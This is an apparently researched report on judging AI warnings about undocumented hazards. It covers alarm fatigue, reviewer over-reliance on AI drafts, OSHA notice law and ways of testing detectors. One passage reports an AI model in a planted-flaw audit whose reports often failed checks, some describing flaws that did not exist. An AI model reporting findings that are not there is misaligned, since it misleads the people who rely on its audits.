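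*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) recorded where 19 intensive-care physicians looked while treating a mannequin. The physicians chose drug doses, saw an AI recommendation with four kinds of explanation, and could then change the doses. Their eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. They looked at the explanations an average of 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, but a study of 19 physicians is too small to show whether that difference is real. The physicians rated the explanations as useful, but how much they looked at them did not match their ratings.

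Operators' decisions depend on effort as well as understanding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work. Control room operators could similarly accept wrong flags if accepting takes one click and questioning takes a page of forms, or reject correct flags if rejecting is easier.

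### Alarms that people stop answering

Hospital monitors have long raised too many alarms. According to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, fewer than 23% of alarms in intensive care require anyone to intervene. Staff who hear hundreds of needless alarms respond more slowly or stop responding, which is called alarm fatigue.

One intensive-care study, *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, counted a response as effective if a nurse checked the alarm, interpreted it, and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. Only 38.9% of responses met that standard. In the rest, staff delayed responding, ignored the alarm, silenced it or switched it off without looking for the cause. After the nurses received a manual on managing alarms, the share rose to 46.9%.

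Hospital staff distinguish between alarms by severity. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) covers 396,011 alarms recorded in three Swedish emergency departments. At the two busier hospitals, an alarm sounded every 30 seconds on average. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. They slowed down as alarms became more frequent, but only slightly for high-severity alarms, by one second for every 128 additional alarms an hour. For low-severity alarms, they slowed by one second for every 4.8 additional alarms an hour.

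At those rates, doubling the alarms at a busy hospital would delay the response to a serious alarm by about a second and to a minor one by about 25 seconds. These figures may not capture all neglect, because confirming an alarm is quicker than investigating it. Still, the severity label seems to matter a great deal, which is a problem for undocumented hazards because a system has little basis for rating their severity. A cautious designer might well put them in the low category.

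Hospital staff neglect alarms even when perhaps one in five of them matters. In the worked example, fewer than one flag in 100 was right, but the operator should have acted on all of them. Counting on anyone to do that for years would be unwise.

Some of this neglect may be reasonable. A nurse who answers one alarm leaves another patient, so the burden of responding, C, rises as alarms multiply. If staff can respond to only ten of fifty flags, the rule p > C/L is no longer enough to decide which to answer, and they should choose the ones where pL is largest relative to C. Managers could also decide in advance what response each type of flag triggers, so that a tired operator does not have to repeat the calculation.

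### The competence shadow

The same weaknesses can affect people who study a design before anyone builds it. Engineers who use AI for hazard analysis often let it write a first draft and then review it. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that reading the draft first makes reviewers overlook hazards they would have found alone. In Siddique's example, an AI drafts an analysis of mechanical failures and collisions for a robot that helps elderly people at home. The theory proposes four mechanisms and assigns each a number for how much of the reviewer's ability to find further hazards remains after it takes effect.

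| Mechanism | Effect on the review | Assumed share left |
|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | The reviewer thinks in the draft's categories and overlooks how someone with dementia might react to the robot | 0.8 |
| Attention allocation | The reviewer spends most of the time checking what the draft contains | 0.3 |
| Confidence asymmetry | The reviewer doubts, and sometimes drops, hazards that the AI did not list | 0.7 |
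| Time compression | Managers who saw the AI finish in minutes allow less time | 0.6 |

Siddique multiplies the shares because each mechanism reduces what the previous ones left. The product is about 0.10. A reviewer who would find 85% of all hazards working alone would therefore find only about 8.6% of those that the AI missed. If the AI finds 65%, the result is

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 ≈ 0.68.

The company would have done better to give the whole job to the reviewer, who would have found 85%.

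Siddique compares this arrangement with three others.

| Arrangement | Who does what | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| Serial dependency | The AI writes the analysis and one person reviews it | 68% |
| Independent analysis | Three people and the AI work separately, then a lead analyst merges the results | 88% |
| Tool augmentation | People do the analysis and the AI handles formatting and cross-references | 84% |
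| Human-initiated exploration | One person finishes an analysis, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

The last arrangement scores highest because the person records 85% of the hazards before the AI can influence them. The AI then looks for the remaining 15%. Siddique assumes that seeing the human analysis reduces the AI's ability to find new hazards by 30%, and that the person accepts 70% of its suggestions. The total is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65, or about 0.90.

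All of these percentages depend on assumptions. Siddique says that nobody has measured the mechanisms in safety engineering, calls the values illustrative, and asks for experiments to estimate them. The 85% and 65% are also assumed. Siddique maintains that the general conclusions hold for a wide range of values, but some of the comparisons are less secure than they appear in the table.

Independent analysis uses three people, while serial dependency uses one. Three reviewers would raise the serial result to 73%. With one person, the formula for independent analysis gives 84%, which is less than the 85% that this person would find alone. Merging a second list cannot remove hazards from the first, so the assumed values are inconsistent. Unlike the formula, the 85% apparently does not account for blind spots that everyone shares.

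Time matters even more, because in Siddique's model, analysing a system before the AI does helps only if people keep enough time to do it properly. Siddique writes that time compression also affects this first analysis, but the 90% figure doesn't account for it. If managers cut the first analyst's time as severely as they cut the reviewer's, that person would find 51% of hazards and the AI would bring the total to about 67%, no better than serial dependency.

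A good enough AI could also reverse the ranking of the review arrangement and the person working alone. To do so, it would have to find about 84% of hazards by itself according to Siddique's formula, although the paper gives the figure as 74%. The model counts only hazards found, so an AI that added a hundred false items would score the same as one that added none.

The evidence for the direction of the theory is better than the evidence for its numbers. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually ask a colleague for advice after looking at a case themselves, whereas an automated system may present its advice straight away. Neither finding comes from hazard analysis, where the task is to think of things that are missing and the effect of a draft could be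 larger or smaller.

An operator on shift cannot complete a hazard analysis before every flag, but could write down an assessment of the plant at the start of the shift, before opening the system's screen. Occupational Health & Safety's *The Hidden Safety Risk of AI* recommends regular practice of this kind, arguing that supervisors stop scanning for problems once a camera system reliably catches most of them. The article offers no data, but its advice addresses hazards the system fails to flag, which better handling of flags cannot do.

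### Short of a full test

An operator who cannot test a warning can still raise the chance that a flag is right or reduce the cost of acting on it. At the middle value in the earlier table, a flag has a 0.10% chance of being right, which is below the 0.25% threshold for acting, so the operator should carry on as normal.

Suppose the operator asks what could physically have caused the flag, and an engineer suggests a partly blocked cooling pipe. A blockage should also make the pipe warmer on one side, which someone can check by hand or with a thermometer. If that temperature difference appears in 80% of real cases and 10% of false alarms, finding it multiplies the odds by eight and raises the probability to about 0.8%, so the operator should now act. If the pipe is the same temperature on both sides, the probability falls to about 0.02%.

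The mechanism is useful because it predicts something the operator can observe. Its plausibility is weak evidence that the hazard is real, since a language model can write a plausible explanation for a false alarm as easily as for a real hazard. If false alarms and real hazards come with plausible explanations equally often, such an explanation does not change the odds that the warning is correct.

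Independent records can serve the same purpose. The operator might check a second gauge, the maintenance log or accident reports from similar plants, as the Columbia team did when it checked side-effect reports against ECGs. But two gauges wired to the same faulty power supply are not independent, and even a separate record can mislead, as the South Pole ozone readings did. A record that conflicts with the flag should lower the operator's confidence in it, but is not enough reason to dismiss it.

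When there is no time for any of this, a reversible precaution may be the best choice. Suppose that keeping people out of one area for the night costs 2,000 and would prevent half of the 20 million loss. The threshold for acting is then 2,000 / 10 million, or 0.02%, so even the original 0.10% is enough to act on. The same reasoning supports the Ontario researchers' advice to switch patients on ceftriaxone from lansoprazole to another stomach drug. A reversible precaution also gives the operator time to investigate, as long as they set a date for reviewing it. Otherwise, a temporary restriction can become permanent and people can forget the reason for it.

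If a warning is serious but not too urgent, the operator can ask for a separate analysis. The second analyst should get the readings and an open question, such as whether anything looks unsafe, before hearing about the warning. An analyst who first hears that the AI suspects a blocked pipe will probably look at pipes. A second AI model could do this job, like the second reader of the nodule reports, but agreement between two models trained on similar text is weaker evidence than agreement between a model and an engineer who has worked on the plant.

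### Does a flag put the operator on legal notice?

In the United States, an employer who carries on despite a warning may later have to defend that decision. The General Duty Clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires workplaces to be "free from recognized hazards" that cause or are likely to cause death or serious physical harm, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The OSH Act*. The clause covers dangers for which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has issued no specific standard. To prove a violation, according to the National Law Review, the government must show that a condition was hazardous, that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard, that it was likely to cause serious harm, and that a feasible remedy existed.

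A hazard passes the test of recognition if either the industry or the employer recognised it. An industry is unlikely to recognise a danger that nobody has recorded, so an undocumented hazard would often fail unless the employer recognised it. If an AI system flagged the danger before an accident, the result would depend on whether the flag counts as recognition by the employer.

According to Safety+Health's *OSHA’s General Duty Clause*, OSHA's field manual accepts company memos, near-miss reports and formal employee complaints as evidence of what an employer knew, but not offhand comments. That does not settle whether an AI alert counts. An alert that a supervisor discussed in a memo would fit easily, but an unread alert, one of hundreds that day, is a harder case. The Congressional Research Service notes that OSHA can rely on "constructive" knowledge, roughly what an employer should have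 known, so failing to read the alerts may not be a safe defence.

*Using AI to Improve Safety* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, predicts that injured workers will use such alerts in court. If a system repeatedly flags a work area for falls and the company does nothing, the firm writes, lawyers may argue that the company knowingly tolerated a recognised hazard, which could support claims for punitive damages. They may also request the system's logs and present a decision to turn down its sensitivity as "willful blindness". This is a forecast of what lawyers will argue. Morgan Lewis cites no court ruling that treats an AI flag as notice of a hazard, and it sells advice on these risks.

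The examples in that forecast are falls, cranes and moving vehicles, which the industry already recognises as hazards. For an undocumented hazard, an employer could argue that a flag with a 0.9% chance of being right gave it a reason to investigate but not knowledge of a danger. A jury that has heard about the accident might not be persuaded, because it would already know about the one correct flag and the employer would have to bring up the 111 wrong ones.

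Legal risk therefore lowers the operator's threshold for acting on a flag. If ignoring a correct flag adds 10 million in damages to the 20 million loss, the threshold for a precaution costing 50,000 falls from 0.25% to about 0.17%. Legal risk could also tempt a company to avoid installing a system that might create awkward records. But the employer has a duty to protect workers with or without such a system, and the lack of a flag does not excuse missing a hazard. Morgan Lewis also warns that using these tools at some sites but not others can itself become evidence of uneven safety practices.

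Morgan Lewis advises companies to record why they deferred or overrode an alert, to set rules for escalating alerts, and to leave the authority to stop work with people. For a warning that nobody could test, the record could include the estimated probability, the cost of the precaution, which other readings the operator checked, and when somebody would look again. Writing this down takes a few minutes, and it would let a court judge the operator's reasoning rather than just the outcome and give the next shift a reason to keep checking the pipe.

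## What evidence would justify trusting such warnings?

A company that records why it overrode an alert can later note whether the alert was right. Suppose it does this for 50 alerts and finds that 5 were real hazards. The positive predictive value is then about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 21%. Even the lower bound is far above the 0.25% at which the chemical plant's operator should act, so a fairly short record can justify acting on alerts.

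To measure how reliable the warnings are, a company has to investigate all of them or a random sample, because checking only the most plausible ones would probably make the system look better than it is. It also has to record results for familiar and unfamiliar hazards separately, since success with one kind is weak evidence of success with the other.

Investigating a system's flags, however many there are, cannot show how many hazards it missed. Chang and Zhang (2026) illustrate this in *Multi-Agent Screening* with a hypothetical conference where AI reviewers screen 1,000 papers. The AI reviewers forward 200 to human experts, who accept 120, so 60% of the flags are right. The experts do not judge the other 800. If none of those is good enough, the AI found every acceptable paper, but if all of them are, it found only 120 of 920, or 13%. Agreement among several AI reviewers does not show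 that they rejected the right papers, because models with the same blind spot will also agree.

Trusting a system's flags requires a record of past flags that have been checked for accuracy. If the system raises no flag, trusting that conditions are safe requires knowing how often it detects hazards it was not prepared for. That detection rate is much harder to measure, and most test designs only approximate it.

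### Withholding a kind of hazard

The easiest test is to remove one kind of hazard from the training data, train the system on the rest, and count how many of the removed cases it flags. Security researchers do this with attacks on computer networks. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) retrains each detector on harmless traffic and five of six families of attack, resets the threshold on the same harmless traffic to target a 1% false-alarm rate, and measures how much of the sixth family the detector catches. The network and the way of recording traffic stay the same, so the researchers can attribute a drop in detection to the missing family.

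*A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that ordinary classifiers outperformed anomaly detectors on known attacks, but their performance dropped significantly on attacks withheld from training.

The result also depends on which class the evaluators withhold. Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Test*, fitted three standard anomaly detectors to nine classes of pictures at a time and tested them on the tenth. They measured how often a picture from the withheld class got a higher anomaly score than a familiar one. Guessing would give 50%, and a lower figure means that the detector tended to rate the unfamiliar class as more normal than the classes it had trained on. The detectors fell below 50% in 3% of trials with pictures of clothing, compared pixel by pixel, and in 43% of trials with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals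 and vehicles.

Reversing the score would fix those cases and spoil the others, and an operator doesn't know beforehand which kind of danger will occur. Ascárate and colleagues suggest checking how mixed the classes are before relying on such a test. For each picture, they find the most similar pictures and calculate the share that belong to a different class, which was 24% for the clothing and 76% for CIFAR-10. Where the share is high, they would treat the test as a stress test rather than as evidence of a general ability to detect anomalies. At a minimum, evaluators should report the result for the worst withheld class as well as the average.

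Evaluators cannot withhold a hazard from a language model if the developer has already trained the model on text that describes it. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tests models on withheld families of web attack, but acknowledges that a family may not be new to the models. Even with a detector built from scratch, somebody had to identify and label the withheld hazard, and may have chosen the sensors with that hazard in mind.

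### Planting hazards

A planted-hazard test is closer to real use because the system has to find the hazard among everything else in a realistic case. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, ran one with GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models then available. They trained eight models on data from a large trial to predict how stroke patients would fare, then made 24 copies and planted one flaw in each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some added a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

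GPT-6 Astra could submit invented patients and see the predictions, but could not look inside the models or tell which ones Liu and Yang had altered. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. There were three runs for each altered model, and they always agreed with one another, so they provide less evidence than 72 separate tests. The effective number of tests is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 72 / (1 + 2 × 1) = 24,

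where n is the number of runs, m is the number of runs per model and ρ is the correlation between them. The result is really 23 out of 24, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. The one flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversals.

Without the eight unaltered models, a system that flagged everything would get a perfect score. GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of its 24 runs on these models, and its first report passed Liu and Yang's check in only six runs. Of the reports they could check across all the models, 60% failed. Most of the failed reports described real but small irregularities, and 15% of the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model at all.

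The test is weaker evidence about undocumented hazards, because the instructions named the three kinds of flaw to look for. A script that Liu and Yang wrote to detect those three kinds found all 24 flaws. They acknowledge that the study does not show what a language model finds when it isn't told what kinds of flaw to look for.

In a more open-ended part of the study, GPT-6 Astra listed relationships in the unaltered models that it considered medically unexpected, and Liu and Yang checked 601 of them against patients who joined the trial later. Only 11% held up, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. Finding a new medical relationship is a different task from finding a fault, and the models may have contained few real discoveries. Still, this result is a reason not to assume that a system that finds nearly every announced flaw will also be good at finding things nobody has described.

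Evaluators have to check that a planted hazard is really dangerous. *Tampered ML* (2026) plants flaws in the designs of machine learning experiments. Human reviewers see the original and altered designs side by side and choose the sounder one before they learn what changed. They then judge whether the flaw was real and consequential.

It also matters whether the system flagged the case for the right reason. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026), researchers planted 65 defects in scientific software, and their automated checks stopped 64. A language model then read one reviewer's stated reasons for 46 rejections and found that 44 named the planted defect. A test that counted only rejections would have scored the other two as successes. The researchers also submitted 69 changes with no planted defect. Most of the objections to these named real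 weaknesses, so some apparent false alarms were correct, as with those judged against experts' reference lists.

### No misses in 60

Suppose an AI system finds all 60 hazards that engineers have planted. Its miss rate could still be above zero, because a system that misses a few percent of hazards could easily get through 60 without a miss. If the true miss rate is q and the tests are independent, the chance of no misses is (1 − q)⁶⁰. To find the highest miss rate that is reasonably compatible with the result, we set this chance to 5%:

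(1 − q)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

After n tests with no misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Here that is 3/60, or 5%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder addressed to surgeons, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a certain complication cannot rule out that it happens in one operation in 20. To lower the bound to 1%, the engineers would need about 300 planted hazards without a miss. A single miss in 60 would raise the bound to about 8%.

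The 60 tests also have to be independent. If the engineers made them by varying 10 basic hazards, and the system always handles variations of the same hazard alike, they have in effect run 10 tests, and the bound is about 26%.

The 5% bound is a cautious limit, not a best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using it in later calculations can backfire. If every miss rate seemed equally likely before the test, the expected miss rate after 60 successes and no misses would be 1/62, or 1.6%. An operator who used 5% instead would overestimate the expected losses from missed hazards about threefold and might pay for precautions that aren't worth their cost. Winkler and his co-authors recommend using whatever else is known about the problem, such as how similar systems have performed.

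All of this arithmetic covers only hazards like those the engineers planted. Suppose that a fifth of the plant's real hazards are of kinds that no engineer thought to plant, and that the system misses all of them. Its overall miss rate could then be as high as

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100% = 24%.

Planting more hazards would reduce the first term and leave the second unchanged. Evaluators can help by hiring people from outside the plant to choose the hazards, or by copying hazards from recent accidents elsewhere, although every planted hazard is still one that somebody has thought of.

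### Testing against the past

A backtest avoids that problem by using hazards that were undocumented at the time. *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators* (Coste, Wong and colleagues, 2025) backtests a statistical method on seven antibiotics, using British general practice records from 1997 and 1998. The method compares each patient with themselves, so differences between patients, such as sex or genes, cannot explain the result. If patients are more likely to develop tinnitus in the 30 days after a prescription than at other times, the method flags the pair of antibiotic and tinnitus.

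The method flagged 14 pairs that appear as side effects on today's drug labels. Nine were already on the labels in 1998, and the other five were not:

| Antibiotic | Effect missing from the label in 1998 |
|---|---|
| Erythromycin | Tinnitus |
| Azithromycin | Pneumonia |
| Clarithromycin | Atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) |
| Clarithromycin | Cellulitis (a skin infection) |
| Clarithromycin | Phlebitis (an inflamed vein) |

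This is evidence that a computer search can flag a hazard before it reaches the official record. But some of the five may have been right by accident. Doctors prescribe antibiotics for chest infections, and Coste and colleagues write that a rise in pneumonia after an antibiotic probably reflects the illness and not the drug. They also name cellulitis as an outcome prone to the same confounding. Doctors may already have been reporting some of the effects elsewhere, since little is known about when anyone first noticed them.

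The researchers also worked with hindsight. Every side effect they looked for had since reached a label, and they picked effects that suited the method. Only 43 of the 162 pairs in their test set had enough data from those years. On these, the method had a sensitivity of 56% and a false-alarm rate of 31%. It missed the link between ciprofloxacin and tendinitis, which was already on the label.

At those rates, an open search of 1,000 pairs that included 10 undiscovered side effects would flag about 6 of them along with 307 harmless pairs.

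### Why later texts spoil a backtest

The statistical method used only the patient records, so information from after 1998 could not have influenced its result. A recent language model's training data almost certainly includes current drug labels. If somebody gives the model the 1998 records and asks what clarithromycin might do, it can repeat the answer from those labels and present it as an inference from the records.

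The model does not need to have seen the answer itself. News articles about patients suing a manufacturer, or guidelines that quietly recommend another drug, also carry information about what people later discovered. In Zhang and Stadie (2026), *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, the authors show how much even a partial leak can distort a score. Let P₀ be the probability that the model would honestly give, Y the outcome (1 if it happened and 0 if it did not), and w the strength of the leak. They assume that the model's actual forecast is

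P = (1 − w)P₀ + wY.

Suppose that, without leaked information, the model would have given a 20% chance that a side effect is real, and it is. The squared error would be (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. A leak with w = 0.5 moves the forecast halfway to the true outcome, to 60%, and cuts the error to 0.16. That is three quarters of the reduction that would come from knowing the answer. The distortion is greatest for outcomes that surprised people, which are the ones that matter in a test of undocumented hazards.

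Several obvious ways to keep later information from a model don't work well. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), telling the model to ignore everything after 1998 fails because models cannot reliably date what they know. *OracleProto* (2026) warns that the published end date of a model's training data does not guarantee that the data contain nothing later. Restricting the model's web searches to old pages is not enough either. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) found later facts in updated articles and panels of related content, and recommends using frozen copies of the web.

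Evaluators often compare a model's scores on events from before and after its training ended. If the earlier scores are better, they suspect a leak, meaning that the model's training data included the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie tried a similar comparison on five leading models, using only events from after each model's training. Four of the models still did better on the earlier events, although the outcomes could not have been in their training data. Models have more information about the period just before their training ended, and that information becomes less useful for later events. The comparison therefore cannot show whether better earlier scores come from a leak or from more current information.

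Researchers recommend looking for a sudden jump in errors exactly at the model's training cutoff, or comparing the model with another whose training ended before the events in question. Neither helps much with the 1998 labels, because a language model trained only on text from before 1998 would be too unlike today's models to serve as a comparison. A more practical design uses only hazards that people recognised after the model's training ended. There may be few of these, and the evaluators still have to avoid giving away the answer in the question. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that choosing test questions with hindsight can reveal the outcomes. For example, asking about clarithromycin and atrial fibrillation hints that the combination is hazardous, so the model should search through all possible pairs of drugs and conditions.

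### Logging flags before anyone acts

The strongest test is to have the system monitor a working plant or hospital while evaluators record each flag with its date, the harm it predicts and what would count as a correct prediction. They then track what happens, both where the system raised a flag and where it did not. Because the criteria are recorded in advance, nobody can reinterpret a vague warning after an accident, and because the events have not yet happened, they cannot be in the model's training data.

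Hospitals already run such tests, often called silent trials, in which staff do not see the AI's output. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London tested a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay in hospital. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes how the hospital stored the model's predictions for 1,052 admissions over six months without showing them to clinicians. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, researchers ran an AI system on chest X-rays in the same way and used the results in a safety case. Practice varies, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes the lack of formal guidance on how to run a silent trial.

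These trials concerned outcomes that hospitals routinely record. When hazards are undocumented, evaluators who hide flags from the control room may be hiding a correct warning about a leak. They could appoint someone outside the control room to read every flag, log any that looks serious, and then step in. Acting on a flag can make it hard to tell whether it was right, so where the precaution is cheap and the possible harm small, the plant could act on a random half of the flags and compare the outcomes with those of the other half.

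Even in a long trial, evaluators can count a miss only if somebody eventually discovers the hazard by other means, so the measured sensitivity will tend to be too high.

Time is the biggest obstacle. The plant that had three serious accidents from unlisted causes in thirty years would produce one suitable test case per decade. Evaluators would need 600 years of operation to collect 60 cases, so a trial would be feasible only if plants pooled their logs, for example 100 plants over six years. Developers would probably replace the AI model several times in that period, and an old model's record is only indirect evidence about its successor.

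### Estimating what both lists missed

Engineers who cannot wait for accidents can estimate the number of defects by comparing two independent searches. Biologists count fish the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking how many marked fish turn up in a second. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes the method for two inspectors, which requires knowing how many defects each found alone and how many both found.

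Suppose an AI system finds 40 real hazards in a plant design, a team of experts finds 50, and 25 are on both lists. The AI found half of the experts' hazards (25 of 50). If it is equally good at finding all other hazards, its 40 are half of the total, which must be 80:

total = 40 × 50 / 25 = 80.

Together, the two lists contain 40 + 50 − 25 = 65 different hazards, so an estimated 15 remain unfound.

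This method works only if finding a hazard on one list makes it no more likely to be on the other. But an AI trained on textbooks and accident reports will tend to find the same hazards as experts who learned from the same books. The next table divides an invented plant's hazards into 50 that the literature covers well and 100 obscure ones. Within each group, the two searches are independent.

| | Well-known hazards | Obscure hazards | All |
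|---|---|---|---|
| Real number | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| AI finds | 30 (60%) | 10 (10%) | 40 |
| Experts find | 40 (80%) | 10 (10%) | 50 |
| Both find | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Neither finds | 4 | 81 | 85 |

The engineers would see the same 40, 50 and 25 as before and estimate that 15 hazards remain, when 85 actually do. The overlap is large because both searches are good at finding the same easy hazards, so the AI's success on the experts' list is a poor guide to its success elsewhere. Hazards that neither search could find don't affect the counts, so adding a thousand more of them would leave the estimate at 15.

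When the two searches tend to find the same things, the formula gives a minimum for the number of items both missed. In Chang and Zhang's conference, the overlap between reviewers implies that they missed at least 150 acceptable papers, so they found at most 44%. The estimate can also be too high. If the experts ask the AI to concentrate on parts of the plant they skipped, the overlap will be small even if little remains to be found. False hazards also inflate the estimate. If only 5 of the AI's 15 additional items are real, the estimated number still to be found falls from 15 to 5, so someone has to check which items on both lists are real before applying the formula.

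Chang and Zhang prove that, without assumptions about the AI reviewers, people can reliably estimate how many papers the reviewers missed only by judging papers they did not pass on. At the conference, experts could read 192 of the other 800 papers, chosen at random, and estimate the number missed to within 50. The same approach works for scans or work shifts, which people can list and sample, but not for hazards nobody has imagined, because nobody can list them. The nearest equivalent might be to choose a few sections of the plant at random and pay a new team to study them much more thoroughly, though that team too will find only what it can recognise.

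### How road-vehicle engineers argue about the unknown

Some safety standards already deal with hazards that nobody has identified. ISO 21448 covers road vehicles that may behave dangerously even when every part works as designed, for instance because low sun blinds a camera. It divides driving scenarios into four areas.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

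Engineers try to move scenarios out of area 3 (unknown and unsafe) by discovering them, and then out of area 2 (known and unsafe) by changing the design. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes using AI for the discovery. A program generates layouts with obstacles such as clutter and narrow passages, and a simulated robot tries to get through. If the robot violates a safety boundary, the layout enters area 2 and engineers look for a remedy. A simulator contains only the objects and physics that people put into it, so this method is better at finding new combinations of known difficulties than new kinds of danger.

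The standard allows some scenarios to remain in area 3. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that manufacturers set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk and must show that unknown scenarios meet them too. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), one possible criterion is that this risk should be no greater than with a competent human driver.

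A test drive can provide evidence about unknown scenarios without identifying them, because the car meets whatever is on the road. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous behaviour occurs less than once in 10 million kilometres, a manufacturer has to drive about 30 million kilometres without an instance (the rule of three). The roads must also resemble those that customers will use. This approach suits cars, which cover huge distances and meet many different situations, but a single chemical plant would take far too long to provide a comparable record.

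ISO 21448 also requires monitoring after the product goes on sale, and the incidents found can indicate how much is still undiscovered. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) studies an estimate for software defects that divides the number of defects seen exactly once by the total number of encounters with defects. If operators log 200 incidents and 8 of the causes have appeared only once, the chance that the next incident has a new cause is about 4%. This estimate is slightly too high on average. But it weights causes by how often people run into them, so a rare catastrophe barely affects it.

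### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's 2024 AI Act also does not require providers to identify every risk. For systems it classes as high-risk, Article 9 requires them to identify and analyse "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights. They must also evaluate further risks revealed by monitoring after the system goes on the market. The high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It may not include a program that only searches medical records for possible side effects.

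These duties concern the risks an AI system creates, not directly the hazards it is supposed to find. An undocumented hazard may be impossible to foresee, but a provider can foresee that its warning system will miss some hazards and that staff will relax when the system raises no flag. The provider would arguably have to address both of these risks.

Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, watch for unexpected behaviour, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Most of this helps with false alarms, which a supervisor can override. When the system misses a hazard, there is no output to override.

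Neither requirement applies yet. According to the National Law Review, amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as energy supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

### Can bounded use be justified without completeness?

Siddique argues that nobody can verify before deployment that a hazard analysis includes every failure that could cause harm. Incidents reveal new kinds of failure, often years after engineers have settled the design, and companies tend to keep their incident records private for fear of lawsuits. Engineers also have no agreed list of failures to check an analysis against, since five experienced engineers would draw five different diagrams of how the same machine can fail. Siddique concludes that people should assess how a team uses AI, for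 example whether its engineers did their own analysis first, and not only whether the tool is accurate.

The alternative is to make a smaller claim and keep checking it. The safety cases that Hodge and colleagues describe cover only stated operating conditions. Independent testers verify the system before it goes into use, and engineers have to maintain the safety case for as long as the system runs, because a logged violation can invalidate it.

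Siddique's point about completeness is correct, but it applies to human experts as much as to AI, as the ice in the Boeing 777's fuel system showed. If incompleteness were enough to rule out a method, nobody could operate an aircraft or a chemical plant. But it does mean that we can't conclude there are no undocumented hazards just because none were flagged.

Monitoring a system in bounded use works well when early failures are small and frequent, as with minor software bugs, but at a fuel depot the first sign that the system missed something could be an explosion. Limits on use don't solve this, because an undocumented hazard can arise well within them, and monitors can miss hazards too, as the theorems on detection show. Where a single miss could be catastrophic, operators need protection that works without anyone identifying the hazard, such as keeping people at a distance or storing less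 fuel.

Much therefore depends on whether the AI adds to existing safeguards or replaces one. Suppose a plant has 80 familiar hazards and 20 undocumented ones. A human inspector would find 70% of each, while the AI would find 95% of the familiar hazards and 10% of the undocumented ones.

| | Familiar hazards found | Undocumented hazards found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector alone | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 70 |
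| AI alone | 76 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 78 |
| Both, if their misses are independent | about 79 of 80 | about 15 of 20 | 93 or 94 |

A manager who looked only at the totals would replace the inspector with the AI, and the number of undocumented hazards missed would rise from 6 to 18. Any test based on familiar hazards would support that decision. Using both is better, provided the inspector still looks as carefully as before.

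Limited, monitored use is therefore reasonable when the AI supplements other safeguards. It is also reasonable when the AI replaces an inspection, but only for the specific kinds of hazard on which evaluators have compared the AI with that inspection. Nobody appears to have published evidence that would justify relying on such a system to rule out undocumented hazards. The table lists what each use requires.

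| Use of the AI system | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Suggesting possible hazards that people can check cheaply | A record of adjudicated flags showing that enough are right to repay the checking |
| Prompting a cheap, reversible precaution | The same record from similar sites, with a positive predictive value above the cost threshold |
| Prompting a costly or irreversible action | A longer record for flags of similar novelty, logged before anyone acted, and independent confirmation of the particular flag where time allows |
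| Adding a second check to a human inspection | A record of adjudicated flags, and tests with planted hazards showing that inspectors do not become less careful |
| Replacing an inspection for specified kinds of hazard | Planted-hazard tests and a silent trial showing sensitivity at least equal to the inspection's, random checks of unflagged cases, and continued monitoring |
| Taking the absence of a flag as evidence that no undocumented hazard exists | Measured sensitivity to many hazards that people recognised only after the system had logged its output, pooled from many sites |
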